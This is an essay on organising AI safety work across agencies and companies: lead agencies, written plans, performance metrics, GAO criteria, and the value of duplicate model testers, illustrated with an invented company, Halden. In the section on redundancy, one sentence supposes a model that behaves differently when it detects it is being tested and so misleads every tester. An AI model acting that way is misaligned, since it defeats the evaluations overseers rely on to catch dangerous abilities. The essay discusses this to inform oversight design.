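# Organising AI safety programmes across government and companies: leadership, written plans and performance metrics

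## What has to be coordinated, and the forms coordination takes

An AI safety programme is a set of activities through which one or more organisations try to reduce harm from AI systems. Most of the activities fall under five tasks: testing models for dangerous abilities, setting technical standards, funding research, handling incidents, and enforcing the law. Governments and the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, both run such programmes. In the United States and Britain no single body performs all five tasks, so someone has to coordinate them. People who run or study these programmes disagree about whether coordination needs one leader, whether it needs a written plan, and whether fixed targets help.

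Testing means giving a model hard tasks in a controlled setting to see what it can do, for example whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a power company's software. Companies test their own models, and government technical bodies called AI safety institutes, such as CAISI in Washington and UK AISI in London, test them from outside. The United States also uses the National Security Agency (NSA), its signals-intelligence service, to test hacking ability, presumably because much of what the government knows about offensive hacking is secret. Standards mostly come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance and cannot fine anyone. Grant agencies, defence budgets and private foundations fund research. When an attack hits a hospital or a utility, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues warnings and advice. The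 Justice Department prosecutes crimes, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues firms that deceive consumers.

Law accounts for much of this division. Each agency acts under its own statutes, and a standards body cannot prosecute anyone, however much it knows about a model. Skills and security clearances divide the work further, and the companies hold the models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public reporting of the tests.

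Work on even a narrow subject can be spread across many offices. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, yet it gives tasks or a consulting role to more than ten offices (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury forms a clearinghouse for software flaws. CISA helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, the budget office looks for grant money, and the Attorney General prioritises prosecutions.

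### Six forms of joint work

Two works help to sort the possible arrangements. *Government Performance Management* (2023), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has an appendix listing the mechanisms that federal agencies use to work together, alongside eight practices for making them succeed. The list of mechanisms is descriptive and rather miscellaneous, ranging from presidential advisers to shared databases. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) offers a theory. It defines a network as three or more legally autonomous organisations that pursue a collective goal as well as their own goals, and divides networks into three types according to who brokers their decisions. In shared governance, no single organisation has this role. In the second type, a member has it and is called the lead organisation, and in the third,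 it belongs to a separate "network administrative organisation".

In shared governance, the members of a network make all its decisions together, have roughly equal power, and have no separate administrative office. Much everyday cooperation between agencies looks like this, sometimes backed by a memorandum of understanding.

A *council or task force* adds meetings, a chair and usually a mandate. GAO found that agencies use the words council, committee, commission, task force and working group more or less interchangeably, so readers can learn little from the name. It matters more whether department heads attend or send programme staff.

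In the *lead agency* form, one member takes charge while continuing to do its own share of the work. GAO describes this as making one agency accountable for an initiative, particularly when several agencies have different statutory authorities. In Provan and Kenis's version, all major decisions go through the lead, which may pay the administrative costs itself or control outside funds.

A *White House or cabinet appointee*, whom the press often calls a czar, coordinates from above. GAO describes a presidential appointee "solely focused on an issue of great magnitude". The current American example, which combines an appointee with a task force, fits that description only loosely. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump chose the serving head of US intelligence to lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the president's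 preferred term for AI). According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office, and the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

The *separate network office* exists only to run the network, not to provide services. Provan and Kenis say it can be as small as one facilitator or as large as an organisation with a director, staff and a board drawn from the members. GAO's nearest equivalent is a specially created interagency office "with its own authority and resources".

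Finally, a legislature can eliminate the gaps by creating a *merged agency*. The familiar example is the US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress assembled from 22 existing bodies after the September 2001 attacks. A merger falls outside Provan and Kenis's theory because the merged parts are no longer autonomous.

The forms of coordination differ most in who can give orders, who controls the budget and who is accountable for failure. The table shows the usual arrangements, though a statute or presidential order can change any of them.

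| Form | Who can give orders | Who holds the money | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of equals | Nobody; members agree or they don't | Each member, for its own work | Each member for its own part, nobody for the whole |
| Council or task force | The chair sets the agenda; members command only their own staff | The members | The chair in name, the members jointly in practice |
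| White House or cabinet appointee | The president or prime minister, if the appointee can persuade them | The agencies | The appointee, to the president or prime minister |
| Lead agency | Its head, over its own staff and whatever else the law grants | The lead for its share, sometimes for a joint fund | The lead agency |
| Separate network office | Its director, within the office's charter | The office for running costs, sometimes for a pooled budget | The director, to the members or the founder |
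| Merged agency | Its head | Its head, within what the legislature votes | Its head |

Provan and Kenis expect the best form to depend on four conditions: how widely members trust one another, how many members there are, how far they agree on goals, and how much the task requires network-level skills, such as monitoring quality or settling disputes. Shared governance should work when trust is widespread, members agree on goals, and there are fewer than six to eight of them. A lead organisation should suit a moderate number of members who trust one another less and agree less on goals, because they only need to trust the lead. A separate office should suit larger networks with more agreement on goals and a high need for network-level skills.

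The section of Order 14409 on frontier models gives roles to six bodies (the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST) and allows for others. Even before any company joins, that is at the limit of how many members Provan and Kenis think can coordinate as equals. But their conditions are propositions derived from earlier literature, and *Modes of network governance revisited*, a review of the empirical papers citing them, concludes that the theory needs more development and testing before it can guide practice. The theory also fits government awkwardly, because it assumes that no hierarchy stands over the members, whereas most federal agencies answer to the president. It probably applies better to the link between agencies and companies, where participation is voluntary.

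### Lead, authority, resources and answerability

A body can be "in charge" of AI safety in four separate senses, which discussions often conflate. It may hold the title of lead. It may have authority, meaning the legal power to make others act. It may have resources, meaning a budget and staff. And it may be answerable, meaning that an identifiable person or institution can demand an explanation when the work fails and impose a consequence. An accountable lead, in the strict sense, needs the title and the answerability but may lack authority and resources.

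The Treasury's position under Order 14409 shows how far leadership can be separated from authority, resources and answerability. The Treasury leads on the clearinghouse, which the White House launched in July 2026 as Gold Eagle. It must consult the NSA and CISA but gained no power to command them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury did not specifically request clearinghouse money in its 2027 budget. The order also does not require reports on how the clearinghouse performs. The NSA's director is in nearly the opposite position. Three departments share the lead on frontier models, but he makes the most important decision, whether a given model crosses the threshold.

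Clayton has the title and answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, but his authority looks thin. Cybernews, citing the force's charter, describes a group that will review how the government receives reports of breaches and hacks, and recommend improvements under existing authorities. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* likewise notes that the administration is not presenting the force as a conventional regulator. Answering to a president also differs from answering to Congress or the public. The White House discussed its framework for evaluating models' cyber risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but, according to Semafor's *View*, does not plan to publish the details. The column defends this, arguing that the science of testing is immature and some findings are strategically valuable. That may be right, but without the details outsiders have little to check the testers' work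 against.

### Inputs, outputs, outcomes and milestones

Answerability also requires some agreed sense of what success would be, and here four more words need separating.

An *input* is what a programme uses up, such as the salaries of the cybersecurity specialists whom Order 14409 tells the personnel office to recruit. An *output* is what the programme produces. Gold Eagle's output could be measured by the number of reported software flaws its staff confirm each month. An *outcome* is the change that justifies the programme, such as fewer or less damaging AI-assisted break-ins at hospitals. A *milestone* is a dated step that an outsider can check.

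A programme can produce a lot of output with little effect on outcomes. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle takes in reports of flaws, validates them, removes duplicates and passes qualifying reports to CISA's existing disclosure process. A hospital becomes safer only when somebody writes a patch and the hospital installs it, so the count of confirmed flaws could double while the number of break-ins stays the same. In Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but accepted that it could help organisations decide which flaws to patch first.

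A milestone also needs a result that can be checked, not just a deadline. Order 14409 required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse within 30 days, by 2 July 2026, and anyone can compare that date with the public launch, which Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* puts at 14 July. The Pentagon had the same 30 days to "prioritize" the defence of its own systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that it had missed that deadline.

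### An invented case

Suppose a fictional company, Halden, gives the government 30 days of early access to its next model before releasing it to selected customers, as the voluntary scheme in Order 14409 allows. On the ninth day, testers find that the model can, with almost no human help, break into control software that many water utilities use. In the remaining 21 days, someone has to repeat the test to confirm the result, warn the utilities without revealing to attackers how the attack works, talk to Halden about delaying the release or adding safeguards, and decide whether any law applies.

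That last job is difficult because the Attorney General's instructions in the order concern people who use AI to break into computers, which Halden has not done, and the order expressly avoids creating any licensing requirement for new models. Even so, the Congressional Research Service records that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so officials have found some way to compel a company outside the voluntary scheme. Coordination has to include deciding who should use it on Halden, and on what evidence.

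If the agencies coordinate as equals, the testers ring the people they know at CISA and the Justice Department. This may be the fastest route if those people trust each other. But the testers got access under nondisclosure terms, and each agency's lawyers may want to decide separately what it can share. Halden might get two calls with conflicting requests, or none if each agency assumes another has rung.

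A task force lets people coordinate directly, provided that the right people belong to it. CISA, which would warn the utilities, is "nowhere to be seen" in the Super Intelligence Force, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The legal question might have to pass through more than one group. In November 2026 the Justice Department created its own task force to work with Clayton's, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* reported, so the two groups would first have to agree on which of them was handling Halden.

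A White House appointee can get Halden's chief executive and four agency heads on the phone within the hour, but has no budget to pay for extra staff if CISA needs them for the weekend. Prosecutors have good reason to resist instructions from a political office about a particular company. An appointee who also runs the intelligence agencies may have moved on to another crisis by Monday.

If one agency leads, the choice of agency matters a great deal. The NSA would test models very well, but an intelligence service sometimes has reasons to keep a newly found flaw secret, and the warning to utilities could be delayed while officials argue over whether to disclose it. CISA would send the warning first and then depend on the NSA to determine whether the model crosses the threshold. The Treasury knows banks best. According to Mondaq, the Treasury's public statements on Gold Eagle suggest an early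 emphasis on financial institutions, which may leave water companies with less attention at first.

A separate network office would have someone working full-time to follow up on the four tasks, ideally using a procedure the agencies had rehearsed. But it would employ no testers or prosecutors, so it could only ask others to carry out each step. It would also depend on companies' willingness to talk, which depends partly on the law. When Gold Eagle began, the core legal protections for firms that share cyber information ran only to 30 September 2026. If such protections lapse, Halden's lawyers may advise it to say nothing, whichever form of coordination the government has chosen.

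The head of a merged agency could order the second test and the warning on the same afternoon. Unless the merger included the prosecutors, another agency would still make the legal decision. If the merger did include them, Halden would have volunteered its model to an agency that could punish the company, and the next company might hesitate to do the same.

People draw three lessons from problems like Halden's. Some want a single accountable lead working to one comprehensive written plan with measurable milestones, because otherwise no one has to answer for tasks that fall between agencies. Others want several independent bodies with their own powers and expertise, because they can check one another and one body's mistake need not spread to the rest. A third group wants officials to keep their discretion rather than be bound by fixed plans and targets, because AI changes faster than plans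 do and targets can draw effort towards whatever is easiest to count.

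## The case for one lead, one plan and shared measures

The fullest version of this case comes from GAO, the US government's auditor, which has spent about twenty years writing down what it thinks joint programmes need. Congress has put some of the same ideas into law. GAO developed its ideas through work on subjects such as wildfires, homelessness and veterans' health care, so anyone who applies them to frontier AI has to argue that the problems are alike. That argument depends on how the tasks are connected, who is responsible for them, and how an outsider could tell that they had gone wrong.

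### Why joint work might need an owner

The tasks in an AI safety programme depend on one another. In the Halden case, CISA could not write a useful warning to the water utilities until testers had confirmed the flaw, and nobody could sensibly ask the company for a delay without knowing how serious the flaw was. When one office runs late, the offices waiting for it run late too, even if they do their own work well.

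Suppose a defence works only if three agencies all finish their parts, and each finishes on time with probability 0.7. If their delays are independent, all three finish on time with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If someone can raise each agency's chance to 0.9, the joint chance more than doubles, to about 73%. The table also covers six agencies, the number with named roles in the frontier-model section of Order 14409.

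| Each agency's chance of finishing on time | All of three on time | All of six on time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 12% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 97% | 91% | 83% |

The 34% figure is a middle case and depends heavily on the assumption that the agencies' delays are independent. Delays often have a common cause, such as a government shutdown or a company that hands over its model late. If the three agencies were always late together, the joint chance at 0.7 would be 70%. Agencies can also delay one another, for example by competing for the same few specialists, and in the worst case the joint chance falls to 10%.

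The calculation also doesn't show whether a lead would make any agency more punctual, only how valuable that would be. Making fewer tasks depend on one another would also improve the odds, and it doesn't require a lead. Two agencies that each have a 0.7 chance of finishing on time will both do so 49% of the time.

Officials answer first for their own agency's work. GAO's *Results-Oriented Government* (2005) lists other barriers to collaboration, including conflicting missions, concerns about protecting jurisdiction and control over resources, and incompatible procedures and computer systems. These conditions may leave a shared task with no clear owner, so that it doesn't get done. GAO gives the example of radioactive materials in medical and industrial equipment, which terrorists could use in a dirty bomb. In 2021 several federal agencies were supporting research into alternatives, but they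 risked working at cross purposes because they had no strategy connecting their efforts and no agreed goals or measures.

Examples like this support the claim that every task needs an owner. The case for giving all the tasks the same owner also depends on the conflicts between them. If the NSA and CISA disagree about disclosing a flaw, having a separate owner for each task doesn't resolve the disagreement, because someone has to decide for both agencies. GAO finds that a single leader centralises accountability and speeds up decisions, but also that agencies which share the lead are more likely to support the effort.

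Finally, a congressional committee, a journalist or a court can see that a programme is behind if its managers said in advance what they would achieve and by when. Otherwise, the managers can describe almost any result as progress. Outsiders can detect some common harms without a stated goal, since anyone can count hospitals that attackers have shut down, whether or not a plan mentions them. Advocates therefore go too far when they claim, as they sometimes do, that only a stated goal lets an outsider detect failure. The claim is much closer to the truth for rare and very large harms. A programme to prevent a catastrophic AI-assisted attack could do nothing useful for five years and still show a perfect record because nobody had attempted one. Missed milestones would be one of the few early signs of trouble, even allowing for agencies that learn to game them.

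### What GAO would ask of a joint programme

GAO's 2023 list turns this argument into eight practices, each with a few questions for the agencies involved. The table gives the questions in plainer words.

| Practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | Have the agencies identified the shared problem? Have they defined short-term and long-term outcomes? Do they revisit them when needed? |
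| Ensure accountability | How will they monitor, assess and report progress? Do they have standards for judging each person's contribution to the joint work? Can they recognise and reward it? |
| Bridge organisational cultures | How will they build trust? Do their policies and procedures work across agency boundaries? Do they agree on terms and definitions? |
| Identify and sustain leadership | Is there a lead agency or person? If several share the lead, have they agreed who does what? How will leadership last over the long term? |
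| Clarify roles and responsibilities | Does every participant know its role? Have they agreed how to make decisions? |
| Include relevant participants | Is everyone relevant taking part? Do they have the right knowledge and skills? Do they bring different perspectives and expertise? |
| Leverage resources and information | Where will the staff come from? Where will the money come from, and does the law allow agencies to pool it? Do they have the tools to share data? |
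| Develop and update written guidance and agreements | Where appropriate, have they put their agreements in writing? How will they monitor and update them? |

Agencies do fail these questions, even though most of them sound obvious. The Energy Department's nuclear clean-up office tried to track research across 16 sites without a common definition of "research and development". The sites interpreted the phrase differently, so the office could not be sure that it was collecting consistent information. A joint count of AI incidents would have the same problem if CISA, the NSA and the companies each defined "incident" differently.

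The closest example in GAO's report of combining a lead, a plan and measures is the transfer of a laboratory, the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, from the Department of Homeland Security to the Department of Agriculture. Agriculture made a successful transfer part of the performance standards for its leaders and other staff. It also began a master schedule that linked each task to the tasks that had to come before it, so that managers could see what a delay would hold up. In 2020 GAO judged the transfer to be on track. Most AI safety work, however, lacks the clear end point of a laboratory transfer.

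GAO also says that not every joint effort needs a formal agreement, although a document helps keep the work consistent when leaders change. The Super Intelligence Force has a fairly strong reason to have a written document, because its leaders all hold other jobs.

For larger efforts, GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2004) describes what a national strategy should contain. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration published seven strategies on terrorism and related threats, and a House subcommittee asked GAO to assess them. GAO looked for six characteristics:

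- the strategy's purpose, its scope and how its authors developed it
- a definition of the problem and an assessment of the risks
- goals and activities, with priorities, milestones and performance measures
- the cost, the source of the money, and where spending would reduce risk most
- who will carry out the work, and how they will coordinate
- how the strategy fits with other strategies and with the plans of lower levels of government

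All seven strategies set goals and listed activities, but they generally lacked priorities, milestones or performance measures. None fully covered resources or how it fitted with other plans. The National Security Strategy, the broadest of the seven, partly met one of the six characteristics and met none of the others. GAO acknowledged that even general statements had some value because so much needed doing quickly in 2001 and 2002, and that two presidential directives of December 2003 later supplied some of the missing priorities and milestones. It also pointed out that the federal government does not control many of the organisations that have to carry out a national strategy. The same is true of AI, since private companies hold the models.

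On the same test, Order 14409 would do well on roles, fairly well on deadlines, and badly on money and performance measures, although it is not a national strategy.

Another set of criteria comes from the High-Risk List, GAO's register of federal activities that are vulnerable to waste, fraud or mismanagement, or that need an overhaul. According to Government Executive (2017), a trade magazine for federal managers, GAO worked with the executive branch in 2000 to define what an agency must show. The five criteria are committed leadership, the capacity to fix the problem (people, money and systems), an action plan that addresses root causes, monitoring of whether the fixes work, and demonstrated progress. Since 2015 GAO has published a scorecard that rates each criterion as met, partially met or not met.

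The criteria are stricter than the eight practices about what a plan should contain. GAO explained in 2022 that each action should have a responsible party, a target completion date and significant milestones, and that senior leaders should hold the named officials to them. For Gold Eagle, this would mean that one identifiable person had to explain why if, for example, the clearinghouse had not agreed on a format for companies' reports by a given month.

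### How Congress wrote the idea into law

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA) first required most agencies to set goals, measure their performance and report on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA)* (2012). The law worked mainly agency by agency. GAO complained in 1997 and again in 2004 that the law had done too little about problems that cut across agencies.

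The George W. Bush administration then tried to rate the effectiveness of more than 1,000 programmes. The Obama administration thought this tracked too many things. According to Government Executive (2014), it asked agencies to choose a few priorities, name a leader for each, review progress every quarter and publish the results online. Congress made this approach permanent while it was still a pilot, through the *GPRA Modernization Act of 2010*, which became law in January 2011.

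The Act requires the White House budget office to designate a small number of four-year cross-agency priority goals, each with a goal leader. It requires progress reports every quarter, where the older law required them once a year. The Act also requires agencies to set their own priority goals, and it created performance improvement officers within agencies and a council to connect them. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the cross-agency goals for 2014 to 2018 covered subjects as different as customer service, open data and job-creating investment.

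This strengthens the practical case for a lead, since an administration that wanted an accountable one for AI safety could start without a new statute. The budget office could set a goal such as halving the time between confirming an AI-discovered flaw and repairing it in hospitals, name one official to lead it, and publish the figure every quarter. The Act would give that official a title and some accountability, but little extra authority or money and no power to command CISA or the NSA.

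Even making leaders answerable for their goals took work. In 2014 GAO recommended that the budget office ensure that leaders of agency-level goals had personal performance plans clearly connected to those goals. The budget office added this to its guidance to agencies in 2018, more than seven years after the law began requiring named leaders.

### A lead inside every agency

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which reported to Congress and the president in March 2021, made a proposal specifically for AI. An accompanying paper, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), recommended that every department and agency critical to national security, and every branch of the armed services, appoint a full-time responsible AI lead on its senior leadership team.

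The lead's duties would include training staff, advising on policy, shaping the rules for buying AI systems, sharing good practice with other agencies and deciding how the department governs its AI work, so that the same policies apply across the department. Each agency under the lead would record who is accountable for every AI system and each of its parts, from purchase through operation to maintenance.

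The paper's reasoning is close to GAO's. By 2020 many bodies, including the Pentagon, had adopted principles for AI, but Horvitz and colleagues saw a gap between stating them and putting them into practice. An official with other duties, or a committee, would probably find it easy to neglect putting principles into practice. A full-time official in the senior team has no other duties and can raise the matter with the people who control the budget.

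Two features limit how far the proposal supports a single national lead. It covers AI systems that national security agencies build, buy and use, whereas much of the current worry is about models that companies build and sell. It would also give each agency its own lead. A government that followed it would have perhaps a dozen leads sharing good practice, which looks more like a network of equals than a single person in charge. The paper draws on consultations with academics, industry, civil society and federal agencies, but does not compare agencies with and without such a lead.

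### What the evidence can show

GAO's eight practices are based on some research, but it is limited. For the first version, in 2005, GAO drew on its earlier reports, other literature and interviews with experts. It illustrated the practices with three collaborations, on public health objectives, wildfires, and health care shared between the Pentagon and the Department of Veterans Affairs. GAO said it had not assessed whether the practices it highlighted had improved the agencies' performance in those areas.

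For the 2023 update, GAO's analysts reviewed research on interagency collaboration published between January 2017 and November 2022, and interviewed nine specialists, mostly academics, whom they identified from selected articles. They also interviewed six senior executives who had won a presidential award in 2021 and had experience leading joint efforts, and asked them to validate and update the existing practices. To find examples, they selected 58 of 224 GAO reports from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 for closer analysis. One analyst coded each report, a second checked the coding, and a third helped settle disagreements.

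This method can show that experienced people recognise the practices and see no glaring omissions in the list, and that analysts can agree on when a report describes a particular practice. That makes the list a decent checklist. An official setting up a joint scheme for testing AI models could work through the twenty or so questions with little effort, and may well discover a missing participant or a task without a budget.

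The method cannot show that the practices cause better results. GAO selected its reports from those that discussed collaboration or used its own earlier practices. Where its auditors had judged agencies against those practices, a finding that some agencies "lacked a common outcome" came from applying the list, so it is not independent evidence for the list. The second analyst made the coding more reliable but could not fix this problem. The award-winning executives are also a selected group, because officials who appointed a lead, wrote a plan and still failed are presumably less likely to win awards.

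An invented example shows why the selection matters. Suppose that 20 of 100 joint programmes succeed, and that 80% of both the successes and the failures have a named lead. A researcher who looks only at the successes will find a lead in 16 out of 20 and may well recommend appointing one, even though programmes without a lead succeed just as often.

An earlier GAO study, *Managing for Results* (2014), had exactly this design. It examined four interagency groups, on homelessness, former prisoners, rental housing and the schooling of military children, which GAO chose because they already met its practices for collaboration. The study warned that its findings might not apply to all groups, and it left out groups that respond to emergencies because academic and policy experts had noted that emergencies require a different type of collaboration. That exception covers a good part of AI safety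 work. Agreeing on test methods over two years resembles housing policy in some ways, but Halden's ninth day, with a working attack on water utilities and three weeks to act, is an emergency.

Some of GAO's own examples also fit the theory imperfectly. The State Department had a clear lead on international cyber policy, yet in 2020 officials from six other agencies said they had not known about its plan for a new cyber bureau or been involved in it. Having a clear lead did not ensure coordination in this case, although the department did consult the other agencies before it opened a successor bureau in 2022. GAO also asked the Department of Health and Human Services in 2020 to set a time frame for a national plan for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, and repeated the request in 2021. It closed the recommendation in April 2022 because vaccination was already widespread. A plan might have helped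 the early rollout, which fell short of expectations, but the vaccines apparently reached most of the country without the plan GAO wanted.

### Did goal leaders make a difference?

The GPRA Modernization Act should be a better test because it imposed leaders, goals and reviews on real programmes, but much of the evidence concerns whether officials followed it. FEDweek, reporting on a GAO review, said that the teams working on cross-agency goals were meeting several of the requirements by identifying contributors, describing their strategies and reporting quarterly results. GAO's *Managing for Results*, an earlier review of the interim goals, found gaps in compliance. For example, the published update on the goal for joint government purchasing listed planned actions without completion dates. By 2021, according to GAO, the budget office and the agencies had not fully carried out 24 of its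 recommendations on the Act, including one to produce an inventory of federal programmes.

All this is evidence about reporting, and it shows little about whether customers got better service or firms created more jobs than they otherwise would have.

Work from outside GAO is sparse. The IBM Center for The Business of Government, a research centre on public management, published *Cross-Agency Collaboration*, a case study of the first four-year round of goals, which ended in September 2017. It addresses the right question, whether the new authority had made a difference, but a case study can mainly describe how leaders and teams worked. Measuring the leaders' effect would require comparing the goals with similar cross-agency problems that had no goal leader, or comparing goals that got leaders at different times, with the same outcomes tracked for all of them.

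The IBM Center for The Business of Government also published *The New Federal Performance System*, by the public management scholar Donald Moynihan. The report describes agency leaders' tendency to focus on compliance, rather than on improving performance, as a challenge for the Act. If leaders do this, quarterly reviews take up officials' time and produce reports without changing the underlying work. Moynihan does not conclude that the government should drop the system. His six recommendations include connecting it to goals that motivate public servants and using programme evaluation more directly in decisions. Using evaluation this way would also help to answer the question that existing studies leave open.

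GAO's later work has not closed the gap. In its 2014 study of interagency groups, GAO wrote that the collaboration that agencies needed was still "not sufficiently widespread" more than 20 years after the original Act. By 2026 it had issued more than 40 publications on the newer Act, and the insights in its latest report on cross-agency goals come from discussion groups and interviews.

### The High-Risk List as a reply

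GAO's record with its High-Risk List is good evidence that its advice has been tested in practice. In 2022 GAO reported that it had added 66 areas since the list began in 1990 and had removed more than 40% of them after sufficient progress. It estimated the financial benefits of progress on high-risk areas at more than $626 billion over the 16 fiscal years to 2021. This record covers three decades of actual changes in government, longer than most academic studies of collaboration follow their subjects.

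The case most relevant to AI is the Year 2000 computer problem because, as with frontier AI, much of the risk was in private companies' software and the government needed their voluntary help. Many computers stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900, with unpredictable effects on banks, utilities and government payments. A presidential council set up more than 25 working groups for different sectors, each led by one or more federal bodies. The groups formed partnerships with more than 250 organisations. A 1998 law gave companies limited legal protection so that they could share information about their readiness. The country got through the date change without major national failures, and GAO removed the problem from its high-risk list in 2001.

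GAO's record is impressive, but it supports combining a lead, a plan and measures less directly than it seems to. GAO itself sets the criteria, judges whether agencies have met them and tracks the financial benefits. One of the five criteria is demonstrated progress, so it is partly true by definition that areas meeting all five had improved. The 2022 report drew its lessons from 27 areas that had left the list or narrowed in scope, without a matching study of areas that had done neither. According to GAO's *High-Risk Series*, most areas on the list in 2015 at least partially met the leadership criterion, so committed leaders may be necessary but were not enough to get an area off the list.

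The effect of leadership is also hard to separate from that of other changes made around the same time. The agency that cleaned up after the 1980s savings and loan crisis came off GAO's high-risk list in 1995, after Congress gave it more money and required management reforms. Terrorism intelligence sharing came off in 2017, twelve years after GAO added it, following a statute, a presidential strategy and sustained attention from senior leaders. A sceptic could credit the money for the first removal and the statute for the second.

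The Year 2000 effort had a central council, but sector groups under different federal bodies did much of the work, so it is better evidence for a shared goal with many leads than for a single commander. A plan with milestones suited the problem because everyone knew what the defect was, engineers could test whether they had fixed it, and the deadline could not move. AI safety lacks these advantages. The strongest part of GAO's case for AI is probably the narrower point that when a dangerous test result requires several agencies to act in sequence, someone should know in advance who decides, who pays and who tells the public if the work is late.

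## The case for several independent bodies

Even if every joint task needs an owner, the tasks need not all have the same one. Advocates of several independent bodies argue that specialists understand their own fields, that overlapping work catches errors, that an agency which promotes an industry will police it badly, and that a single lead can fail or fall under political control. These arguments don't all support the same arrangement. Agencies would divide the work by field to make use of specialist knowledge, but they would need to duplicate some of it to catch errors.

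### Knowledge of the field

A medical device regulator knows roughly how often a good radiologist misses a tumour, and which mistakes a hospital would probably notice before they hurt anyone. A bank supervisor knows lending in similar detail. When AI reads scans or approves loans, the regulator for that field is likely to judge it better than a general AI office would. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, make this objection to a single British regulator. They think such a regulator could lack specialist knowledge and impose the same rules on hospitals and law firms.

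The argument is weaker for frontier models themselves. One model may read scans, approve loans and write software. No sector regulator is responsible for finding out whether it could also help build a weapon, so someone else has to test the model before it is used in any sector.

The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) planned for several specialist agencies to test AI models, with one agency coordinating. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Energy Department would lead on nuclear risk, and the NSA would build classified tests of hacking ability. Every agency that tested models had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, and the institute would be the main channel for telling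 a company that its model was dangerous. Under this plan Halden would probably have got one call about the water utilities, even if two agencies had tested its model. The memorandum's statement that AI's use "cannot be relegated to a single institutional silo" is less relevant to the case for several bodies, because it concerns the government's own use of AI for national security and doesn't address who should oversee the technology.

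The broader theory behind such arrangements is *polycentric governance*. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" in 1961 to describe metropolitan areas with many formally independent centres of decision-making. Reformers of the time considered these overlapping local governments wasteful and wanted to merge them. In the early 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared small independent police forces around Indianapolis with the city's large force, using similar neighbourhoods on either side of the boundary. The small forces generally served residents as well or better. Later work on 80 metropolitan areas found that small and medium forces did well at patrols, but crime laboratories and radio dispatch benefited from a larger scale.

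An AI programme organised this way might have one well-equipped laboratory to test frontier models and many regulators to oversee how AI is used. But the comparison with policing has limits. A bad police force mostly harms its own town, whose residents can see that the next town does better. If one agency wrongly clears a model that can attack water utilities, the harm extends beyond that agency's area.

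### What a second tester adds

The political scientist Martin Landau gave the classic defence of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He had been on an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. He argued that airliners are reliable because they contain more than the minimum number of parts. Administrators who remove every overlap from government lose this protection, as well as a way of finding out that something is wrong. Landau wrote that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021).

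Duplicate testers need only one success between them, unlike the three agencies, which all had to finish on time. Suppose a tester fails to notice a dangerous ability in 20% of the models that have it. If a second tester is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both miss the danger in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of these models. Now suppose that a quarter of each tester's misses have a shared cause, such as a flawed test that they both use. Both testers then miss the same 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% of dangerous models. Each also misses another 15% for reasons of its own, and these misses coincide in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of dangerous models. Together, the testers miss 7.25%, nearly twice the 4% for independent testers but still much less than the 20% that a single tester misses.

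| Number of testers | All miss, if mistakes are independent | All miss, if a quarter of misses share a cause | All miss, if half of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 7.3% | 11% |
| Three | 0.8% | 5.3% | 10.1% |
| Four | 0.2% | 5.1% | 10.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from adding the second tester. If a quarter of misses are shared, adding testers cannot bring the combined miss rate below 5%, so after two or three it makes more sense to spend money on different methods than on more testers. The table also shows that a single body given the whole budget would have to cut its miss rate from 20% to about 7% to do as well as two ordinary ones.

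Shared causes of error are likely to be common in AI testing. Agencies may use the same public tests, get the same 30 days of access, or receive the same restricted version of a model from its developer. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could mislead all of them. Separate agencies may therefore provide little independence unless their methods and access differ, and two teams that differ in these ways could provide a good deal even within one agency.

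Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) applied Landau's theory to public transport planning in American metropolitan areas. Bendor argued that duplication can help even when agencies are not fully independent, as the table also illustrates, and that rivalry can improve the work. A planning agency's rival is keen to find flaws in its forecasts. The same might be true of two AI testers that publish their methods, though less so if both keep their results secret.

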